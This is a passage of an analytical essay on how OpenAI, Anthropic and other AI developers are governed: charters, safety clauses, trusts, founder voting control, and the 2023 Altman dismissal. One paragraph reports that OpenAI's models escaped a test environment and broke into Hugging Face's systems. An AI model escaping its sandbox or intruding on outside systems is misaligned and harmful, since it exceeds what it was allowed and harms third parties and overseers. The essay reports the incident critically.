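Anthropic's charter adds a purpose to the interests that the statute requires directors to balance, but it gives no rule for balancing them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) quotes the purpose from the charter in force in October 2026: "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity." Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists this purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests and the interests of affected people, without ranking them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the result as "legal latitude" for the board.

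OpenAI's directors have less latitude on safety and security. State attorneys general supervise charities, and because OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, those of California and Delaware had power over the restructuring that turned its business into a PBC in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest." Delaware's attorney general imposed the same condition after reviewing the plan for more than a year, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that the state would not object.

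The safety clause does not require OpenAI to choose the most cautious option. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Humanity includes patients whom a new model could save, so directors can weigh the harm of delaying its release. Directors who believe humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals could also argue that the mission requires the revenue to do so. The clause forbids them to release a model in order to enrich stockholders, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they released it for that reason or to fund the mission.

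Much also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, because other decisions fall under the ordinary PBC balance. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, regretted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the clause did not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying, where profit may also conflict with the mission. In a later update (2026), the group complained that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security."

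A stockholder might challenge the clause itself. Section 365(a) requires every PBC's board to weigh stockholders' financial interests, but OpenAI's charter forbids this for one class of decisions. The agreement with California relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how the board runs the company. That is a reasonable basis for the clause, but a court may have to settle how the two sections apply together.

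OpenAI also publishes a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, which is separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI says "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The agreement with California requires the company to publish these principles. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise to stop competing would have to be in the corporate charter to be legally binding. Latsonas doubts that a duty as broad as one to humanity can constrain anyone.

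### One decision in three companies

The invented example from the previous section shows how much these differences matter. Early release was worth $20 billion to shareholders, or $15.5 billion after allowing for the 0.5 percent chance of disaster. Suppose some of the company's researchers doubt that the model is safe, and the board must decide whether to delay the release.

| | Ordinary corporation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
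|---|---|---|---|
| May directors wait? | Yes, if they can link waiting to the company's long-run value | Yes, even at a net cost to shareholders | Yes, if they judge that waiting serves the mission |
| May they release early? | Yes | Yes, if a sensible person could approve the balance | Yes, but only if they judge that release serves the mission |
| Must they ignore shareholders' gain? | No | No | Yes |
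| Who could sue over their choice? | Anyone who held a share at the time | Shareholders with $2 million of stock between them | The attorneys general; shareholders with 2 percent of the stock |

Directors of the ordinary corporation can wait almost as safely as the others if they word their reasons carefully. They can justify waiting by citing lawsuits, customers' trust or the threat of new regulation, or they can dispute the 0.5 percent estimate. Waiting is better for shareholders too once the chance of disaster exceeds about 2.2 percent, and a judge could hardly prove that a board was irrational to estimate 3 percent for a new technology. But if the directors accept the lower figure and record in the minutes that the company will sacrifice $15.5 billion to benefit outsiders, a shareholder could cite *eBay v. Newmark* against them.

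Anthropic's directors could write that in their minutes. They could also read the researchers' objections, decide that the benefits to patients and stockholders outweighed a small risk, and release the model. A shareholder who thought this reckless would have to persuade a court that nobody of sound judgment could agree with the board. That would be hard with a risk of 0.5 percent, because sensible people disagree about such risks. The directors would probably violate the statute only in an extreme case, such as releasing the model without asking about the risk at all.

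When OpenAI's directors discuss the release, they should not weigh the $20 billion as a gain to stockholders. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release. If the directors weighed stockholders' profits anyway, the attorneys general could act through their agreements with OpenAI and their power over the Foundation. California's agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so its critics cannot turn to the attorneys general for the same help. The public cannot enforce the balance directly at any of the three companies.

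### Whether wider duties change conduct

Even when the law lets directors consider people other than shareholders, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), directors mostly will not. As Fried and Reiter (2026) summarize the argument in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, investors appoint the directors of for-profit companies and often tie their pay to the share price, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first when interests conflict. Bebchuk and Tallarita also feared that promises to look after everyone would weaken demand for laws that might actually do so.

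In August 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, signed a statement committing themselves to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. To test whether they were sincere, Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies to say who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had approved it. A chief executive would normally consult the board before changing the company's purpose, so most of the signatories probably did not think they were changing it. Some may have believed their companies already treated all these groups well.

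Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal tested that belief in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* by comparing signatories with other firms in the same industries. They found that the signatories had broken environmental and labor laws more often and paid more in penalties. This casts doubt on the signatories' reputation for good conduct, but much of the record predates the statement, so it is weak evidence of whether signing changed anything. The statement also had no legal force, so even if a company signed it and carried on as before, that would not show how directors behave when the law gives them wider duties.

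Constituency statutes offer a better test because they do change the law. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states with such statutes. These buyers often cut costs and load a company with debt, so employees and suppliers had reason to worry. The sellers' directors and executives negotiated gains for shareholders and often for themselves. They obtained very little for anyone else, and the few protections they secured were mostly too weak to matter.

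In *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), William Savitt, a lawyer at a firm known for defending corporate boards, and Aneil Kovvali replied to Bebchuk and Tallarita's 2020 article. They argued that directors can and should consider everyone with a stake in the company, and that Bebchuk and Tallarita had not shown that a duty to shareholders alone would serve those people better. The second point has some force, because if directors neglect employees when the law lets them consider employees, they are unlikely to do more for them when it doesn't.

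A sale is also an unusually hard test. Shareholders are about to leave with cash, and the directors may never deal with the workers again, so the directors lose the usual reasons to keep them happy. Directors who ignore employees in a sale may still treat them decently in a normal year. But a decision to release a dangerous model resembles a sale in that the outsiders who might suffer have little to offer the directors in return. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt that permission alone will protect the public from an AI developer than to doubt that it will help the developer's staff.

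No comparable body of evidence exists for OpenAI's safety clause, which is stricter than a constituency statute and only about a year old. Not For Private Gain's 2026 update quotes testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said other requests for information had also caused delays, and he reported no pushback. His testimony is evidence that somebody at OpenAI can slow a release, but it is weaker evidence that the clause has an effect, because the committee already had such powers before the restructuring and outsiders do not know why it intervened.

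The same update describes a less reassuring case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not have to be stopped. The decision to continue looks like a "safety and security issue" on any ordinary reading of the phrase. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the decision, or whether anyone had considered only the mission.

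### Fig leaf or protection

Critics see PBC status as a way to look responsible without giving up much. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argued that benefit corporations can use the public as a pretext for pursuing profit, and in 2024 they predicted that the status would be a "fig leaf" for OpenAI. They wrote before the attorneys general imposed the safety clause, so their criticism now fits OpenAI less well on safety than on other matters. Greg Curtis runs a nonprofit that owns shares in Patagonia, a clothing company that is also a benefit corporation. He told Latsonas that the form could slip into "greenwashing completely," and he shared Jensen's worry about directors who can choose among several aims.

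The best argument for PBC status is that it protects directors who already want to be careful. The business judgment rule covers most of what they might do, so the added protection is modest, but it applies when caution is obvious and expensive. A PBC's board should be able to reject a high bid from a buyer with a poor safety record, whereas an ordinary board that had decided to sell for cash would have trouble doing so. The status also lets directors give their real reasons. An ordinary board that delays a model out of concern for the public has to justify the delay in terms of long-run profits, so outsiders cannot judge its actual reasons.

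This protection does not make an indifferent director careful. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to offset the pressure for profit. Directors can use that discretion for the public or for investors, and Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument suggests that they will tend to favor whoever appointed them. Both companies have taken at least some of the power to appoint directors away from their investors.

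## Who appoints and removes the board

Dismissing directors is usually quicker than suing them. A shareholder who sues over a breach of duty must find out what the directors knew, wait for a court and overcome the business judgment rule. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually replace directors at will, and Delaware law lets them do so by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. Because directors know this, majority holders seldom have to remove them.

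In the invented example of an early release, suppose four of a PBC's seven directors want to wait, which would cost shareholders $15.5 billion, and three want to release the model. The law permits either choice. If investors elect all seven directors, they can replace the four, and the new board can lawfully release the model. If investors elect only three, the release is delayed. The outcome depends on who appoints the directors, since their duties are the same in both cases.

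The power to appoint and remove directors has limits. Directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever chose them, and they sometimes disappoint their backers. They depend on managers for most of what they know. Dismissing them after a dangerous release does not undo the release. A company that takes this power away from investors must give it to someone else, and somebody must be able to choose and remove those people. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given it to mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who control or appoint a company's board to protect its stated mission.

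### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Since the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of OpenAI's for-profit company. Other stockholders have a limited right to remove directors, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

At the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26 percent of the stock and Microsoft about 27 percent. New investment has since diluted both stakes. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $110 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If the whole sum bought new shares and nothing else changed, each earlier holder would keep 730/840 of its former percentage, leaving the Foundation with about 22.6 percent and Microsoft with about 23.5 percent. The Foundation's power over the board did not shrink in proportion, because it comes from special voting rights, not from the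 number of shares the Foundation owns.

The stake gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company's growth. A foundation that owned 22.6 percent of the developer in the invented example would gain about $3.5 billion from early release. OpenAI's Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after fifteen years. The Foundation would spend its gains on charity, and its mission takes priority over its wealth. Still, its directors have to resist a financial temptation that a guardian without stock would not face.

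The larger weakness is that the two boards overlap. At the time of the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a reckless release, mostly the same people would decide whether the Foundation should dismiss them. Delaware's attorney general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, but two would still be a minority.

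The one advantage of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear about problems early, whereas a separate board that met a few times a year would know only what managers chose to report. But the Foundation can learn of problems early without having directors judge their own decisions. Kolter, for instance, is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

Kolter's Safety and Security Committee can order safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This is more power than most corporate boards give a committee, and it can prevent harm, whereas dismissing directors mostly punishes them afterward. But the committee is part of the Foundation's board, so its independence depends on that board. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors without an outside vote. If they neglect the mission, the main outside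 check is the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Two elections at Anthropic

Two bodies choose Anthropic's directors, and outside investors control neither. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the arrangement, based on the final prospectus from the company's November 2026 listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects four of the seven directors through a single share of Class T stock. The trustees can also remove the directors they elect. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of that vote through a single Class F share.

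Public investors hold Class A stock, which carries one vote per share. Anthropic (2026) announced that they had bought 1.127 billion of these shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company warned buyers they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote." The founders' one share carries 50.1% of the combined vote, or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote. If Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, the founders gain just over a billion votes without buying anything.

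The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. New buyers could read the terms and decide not to buy, but people whom Anthropic's models might harm had no such choice.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the founders' shares make up roughly 9 percent of the company and are worth about $139 billion at the offering price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg noted that they could give away 98 percent and keep their say over the controlling vote. This is worrying in terms of the agency problem, because they would then bear little of the cost of waste. But it may help the public, because they would also gain little money from an early release. They could still want to win the race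 for other reasons.

A majority of the seven founders, or four people, decides how the Class F share votes. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could therefore control a majority of the general vote.

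Giving shares to charity does not always pass on the votes either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies, filed with the prospectus, under which Dario Amodei votes the shares of charitable stockholders. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, but these are Class N stock, which has a claim on profits and almost no votes. The fund can spend money for the public's benefit but has little say in how Anthropic develops AI.

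### The people who choose Anthropic's majority

The Trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October.

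The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of the board. Advance notice gives management a chance to object to an appointment but no power to veto it.

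Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support that judgment. Their backgrounds need not disqualify them, because their main job is to judge directors, and experience of large institutions helps with that. But they also have to recognize which candidates would press managers about a dangerous model, and notice when a director has stopped doing so.

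The Trust has been slow to use its power to choose a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still vacant in early October. That left three directors in the Trust's seats (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative). Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months, he could have decided a vote that split the board between the Trust's directors and the rest.

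Even with a full board, the trustees do not have complete control. Zinner noted that one of the Trust's four seats needs a further approval, and the other three are not a majority of seven. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they cannot halt a release themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors to do it or replace them with people who would. The October charter did entitle the Trust to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

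The Trust has an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation because its share pays nothing and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In the invented example, the Trust would gain nothing from the early release that earns the Foundation billions. The trustees also do not sit on the board they appoint, so they can dismiss directors without losing their own positions.

### The Failsafe

In 2023, Anthropic said that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this provision the Failsafe and did not publish the size of the majority. Critics called it a kill switch, because the Trust offers little protection from investors if they can take away its powers.

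The charter let stockholders convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed, so loops concluded that any way of overruling the trustees had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as operating under undisclosed rules. Four days later, as Rijo reported, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as public exhibits to its prospectus.

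Mowshowitz read the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees joined them. Employees vote on such protections through a fifth kind of stock, Class E, which has no claim on profits and carries votes on only a few matters. The co-founders receive no Class E stock, and holders lose theirs if they go to work for a rival.

This changes the old objection, because outside investors cannot dismantle the Trust over the founders' opposition. Amazon and Google, which held 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company after the offering, have no general vote. The people who might overrule the trustees now work at Anthropic or founded it. They may well care more about its mission than a pension fund would, but they also run the business that the Trust is supposed to restrain, and many own a lot of its stock. Parliament's veto reassured the Crown's lenders because Parliament represented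 people who lost money when the Crown defaulted. Anthropic's employees would bear some of the harm from a disaster, as everyone would, but unlike most people they would also share in the profit from taking the risk.

There is a good argument for some kind of Failsafe. Without one, four or five people who choose their own successors could mismanage a company worth $1.5 trillion, and nobody could remove them. Jesse Fried, a law professor, made this complaint to Fortune (2026) about the independent board that guarded the social mission of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company, under Unilever's ownership. He said the board's members could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

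Fried's complaint shows that someone should be able to remove the guardians, but not that it should be the founders and staff. A court could remove them on proof of misconduct, or an outside body could share the decision. The employees' vote is still a useful check, because the founders would have to persuade thousands of people who could hear the trustees' side. It would be a weaker check in a dispute over money, or one where the staff admired the chief executive. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly supported Sam Altman when its board dismissed him in 2023.

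Once the founders' share disappears, ordinary stockholders will control the general vote but will gain power over the board only slowly. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so stockholders will normally need cause to remove a director early. The Trust will keep its majority. According to KSL, Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who does not support the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the public would have only the lenient balancing duty to rely on, since no sympathetic body would appoint the directors who apply it.

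Investors without votes can still have influence through contracts. Zinner described agreements in which suppliers of chips and computing power also finance Anthropic, with payments that depend on delivery milestones and other conditions. Rijo reported that the funding Google promised depends partly on revenue targets. So even if the Trust protects directors from being voted out, they may still worry that a delayed model will hold up money the company needs. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its rights to press Anthropic.

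### Founders who cannot be outvoted

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders choose the directors, and no person or body is charged with protecting a mission. Mark Zuckerberg owns Meta shares that carry ten votes each. In 2025 he held about 13 percent of the company's stock and about 61 percent of the votes, enough to elect every director by himself.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together had about 52 percent of the votes at Alphabet, its parent company, in 2025. Neither had a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed, unlike at Meta, where one founder holds a majority. Alphabet also has a class of stock with no votes.

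Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has no outside shareholders or independent board of its own. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, including a separate legal structure, and had failed. The founders had sold the company to Google in 2014, so they could not force it to agree.

xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Before the merger, Elon Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's stock and 79 percent of its votes. SpaceX paid for xAI with new shares, which changed these figures, but Musk controlled both companies.

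| Company | Who chooses the directors | What is left to other investors | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation chooses all of them | A limited right to remove directors, but not to choose replacements | The Foundation, under the eye of two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three | At most 49.9 percent of the vote for three seats | The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust; the founders' share ends when fewer than three remain |
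| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 39 percent of the votes | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | About 48 percent of the votes, decisive only if the founders split | Page and Brin |
| SpaceX | Musk | About 21 percent of the votes before the merger | Musk |

Founder control has become common in new technology companies. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41 percent of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control improved performance, because founders of exceptional businesses can demand more votes from investors who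 are eager to buy.

The returns also don't measure how the companies treated outsiders. A founder who cannot be outvoted can refuse a profitable but dangerous release without shareholders being able to punish the refusal, but can also approve the release over everyone's objections. The outcome depends on the founder's judgment, and the public cannot replace the founder if that judgment deteriorates. Anthropic's arrangement reduces this risk by requiring several founders to agree and by giving most board seats to the Trust, though the founders may be able to overrule the Trust with their employees' help.

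### Chocolate and insulin

Foundations controlled large companies long before OpenAI's did. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave his fortune to a school for orphans in 1918, and the school's trust still holds about 80 percent of the votes in The Hershey Company, largely through shares with ten votes each. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77 percent of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and obesity drugs, but owns about 28 percent of its stock.

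A company can do well without investors who can fire its board. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed more cautiously and survived longer than other companies. Some of this may reflect the kind of business that founders choose to leave to a foundation.

Foundation-owned companies provide less evidence about whether a foundation will give up profit to protect strangers. Hershey's trust needs dividends to run a school, so it usually wants what other shareholders want. In 2002 it tried to sell the company, partly because most of the school's wealth depended on a single stock. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and the trust abandoned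 the sale. The trust was following its mission when it tried to sell, and only an elected official defended the town's interests.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated what the attorney general's intervention cost. Hershey's share price rose by more than 25 percent on news of a possible sale and fell by almost 12 percent when the sale was cancelled, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. They concluded that the intervention had hurt the school as well as other shareholders. The study cannot settle whether stopping the sale was right, because share prices do not measure what the townspeople would have lost. It does show that protecting neighbors from a controlling charity can be expensive for the charity's own beneficiaries.

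Novo Nordisk's foundation showed in 2025 how quickly a controlling owner can change a board. The company had lost ground in obesity drugs to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen steeply. The foundation wanted faster and wider changes to the board than the directors did. In October the chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave, and within a month the foundation's own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had replaced Lund. Ordinary investors might have wanted much the same thing after the company lost sales, so the case does not show that the foundation would also dismiss a board for selling too eagerly.

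The trust that controls Hershey can serve the children at its school by making the company richer. The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, concern the effects of their products, so the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust may have to act against the business they oversee. The Foundation is more like the older foundations, since it owns a large stake and spends money on charity. Anthropic's Trust has no financial interest in the company, which gives it less reason to think like an investor. It also has less experience to draw on, because few bodies have controlled a large company this way.

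### Seats for the people affected

None of the five developers reserves a board seat for someone chosen by users, by workers whom AI might replace or by the public. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are supposed to act for humanity, but the people they serve cannot elect or remove them. By Bovens's definition of accountability, they may be conscientious without being accountable to those people.

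Germany has for decades given workers, one group of stakeholders, seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. These boards appoint and dismiss the managers. Workers elect a third of the members in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. Even with half the seats, workers cannot outvote a united shareholder side, because the chair, whom shareholders can normally choose, has a second vote to break ties.

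Economists had a plausible reason to expect that giving workers seats on the board would discourage investment. Once a company has built an expensive plant, its owners cannot easily take the money back, and workers might then use their power on the board to demand higher wages. Owners who foresee this will build less. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested this prediction in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using an unusual change in German law.

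Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give a third of their supervisory board seats to workers. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most existing ones had to keep their worker directors. Two otherwise similar companies could therefore have permanently different boards because one had incorporated a few months earlier. Jäger and colleagues compared companies formed shortly before and after the change. They also made the same comparison for a legal type of company that the reform did not affect, to check whether firms founded before and after the change differed for other reasons.

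Companies that had to keep worker directors built up more capital, such as buildings and machinery, and more of it per worker. They outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled labor. Wages did not rise relative to what similar workers earned elsewhere, and the study found no clear effect on profits or borrowing costs. One explanation is that a seat on the board gave workers information and a regular place to bargain, so both sides trusted each other enough to plan further ahead.

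This is good evidence against the claim that giving board seats to non-shareholders must ruin a company. It is much stronger than a comparison of German and American firms, because the date of incorporation, rather than the character of the company, determined which firms had worker directors. But the evidence covers firms where workers held a minority of seats, and most were smaller firms that were not competing to build a new technology. The absence of a wage effect also suggests that a third of the seats may let people be heard without giving them much power to change decisions.

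Directors chosen by workers may not protect outsiders either. Employees' representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. They may not have known about the software, but workers and shareholders both gained from selling the cars, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no seat on the board. Employees of an AI developer could be in a similar position, especially if stock makes up much of their pay. They would still be useful as directors because they might hear about a failed safety test before the rest of the board.

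Public representatives would be harder to elect than the worker representatives on German boards. A company knows who its workers are and can hold an election among them. An AI developer affects people in nearly every country, and most of them have no time to study candidates for its board. Users would be easier to register, but they share an interest in getting better models soon. A vote among users would also leave out translators who lost clients to AI and victims of attacks planned with a model's help.

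Governments can appoint directors on the public's behalf, as the United States has done several times. Congress gave the government seats on the board of the Union Pacific railroad in the 1860s, but the government directors did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which insiders overcharged the railroad for its own construction. Comsat, a satellite company that Congress created in 1962, had fifteen directors, three of whom the president appointed. The president also appointed five directors of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, until it failed in 2008. At all three companies, the government's appointees were a minority and owed the company the same duties as the other directors.

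A government seat on an AI developer's board would also be dangerous because the government may be a customer. A president who wanted a model for surveillance could appoint directors who would help provide it. The seat would represent only one country. A panel of citizens chosen by lot, as courts choose jurors, could interview candidates and appoint one or two directors without having to understand the technology in detail. This would weaken politicians' control over the appointment, and drawing the panel from several countries could include more of the people affected.

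Two such directors on a board of seven could not stop a release that the other five supported, but they could insist on hearing from the researchers who objected, put their reasons for dissent in the minutes and ask why the company had rejected a delay. They would also need permission to tell the panel what they had learned, including any dangers, since directors normally have to keep a company's secrets.

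## Who prevails when a board puts the mission first

Even a board with every legal power over a company can depend on other people to carry out its decisions. OpenAI's directors found this out in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him five days later.

At the time, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company under the complete control of a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the business but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation," because its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Fried and Reiter read these arrangements to mean that the directors' only obligation was to the mission.

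### Five days in November

The board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other members were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

On Friday, November 17, the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They had given Microsoft only a few minutes' notice. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.

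Microsoft publicly promised to work with Murati while privately pressing for Altman's return, and Thrive Capital and other investors also pushed for it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission."

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team, and it promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman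 and now said publicly that he regretted it.

The board gave in on Wednesday, November 22, and Altman returned as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until the following March. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

| Decision | Could the board make it in law? | What it needed to make the decision hold |
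|---|---|---|
| Dismiss Altman | Yes | Staff willing to work for someone else |
| Choose his successor | Yes | A successor who stayed on the board's side, which Murati did not |
| Ignore investors' losses | Yes, because its duty was to the mission | Money and servers from Microsoft, or a substitute |
| Let the company collapse | Arguably, if that served the mission | Researchers who would stop work instead of moving to Microsoft |

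No investor or court overruled the directors, because none had the power to. They had to approve Altman's return themselves.

Microsoft's offer changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. If OpenAI had closed, its research would have stopped for a while, and a director who thought the research dangerous might have accepted that. But with the offer open, most of the researchers could have resumed the same work at Microsoft, under Altman and without a nonprofit board above them. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably prefer to give in.

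Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, reasoned similarly. She told a jury in 2026 that she signed the letter because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. So we can't tell from the 700 signatures how many people admired Altman or feared for their shares. Signing also required little sacrifice. An employee who expected most of her colleagues to leave had little reason to stay, whatever she thought of the dismissal, and in the end nobody had to act on the threat.

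### Reasons given under oath

Campbell was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had filed in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that the trial began in Oakland in April, with many of the people involved in the crisis as witnesses. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the testimony is the best evidence so far of why the board acted.

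Early press accounts mostly attributed Altman's dismissal to a fight over how fast to commercialize AI and how much risk to take. In testimony quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, the former directors gave a broader reason, a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight." According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, McCauley said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. She also described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the safety stakes to rise sharply.

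In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no," as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats over the decision, and Murati now runs a rival company. Altman, asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, said "I believe so." Still, their account explains the dismissal without assuming the directors wanted to sacrifice profit. Directors cannot weigh profit against safety or anything else if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them. An ordinary board might dismiss a chief executive for the same reason, although it would probably have consulted its largest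 investor first.

### How a mission erodes

Even if the directors were mainly worried about honesty, the people who defeated them had a lot of money at stake. Hart and Zingales had explained in 2017 why market pressure tends to wear down a company's social commitments. They called this amoral drift, and their main example was a takeover.

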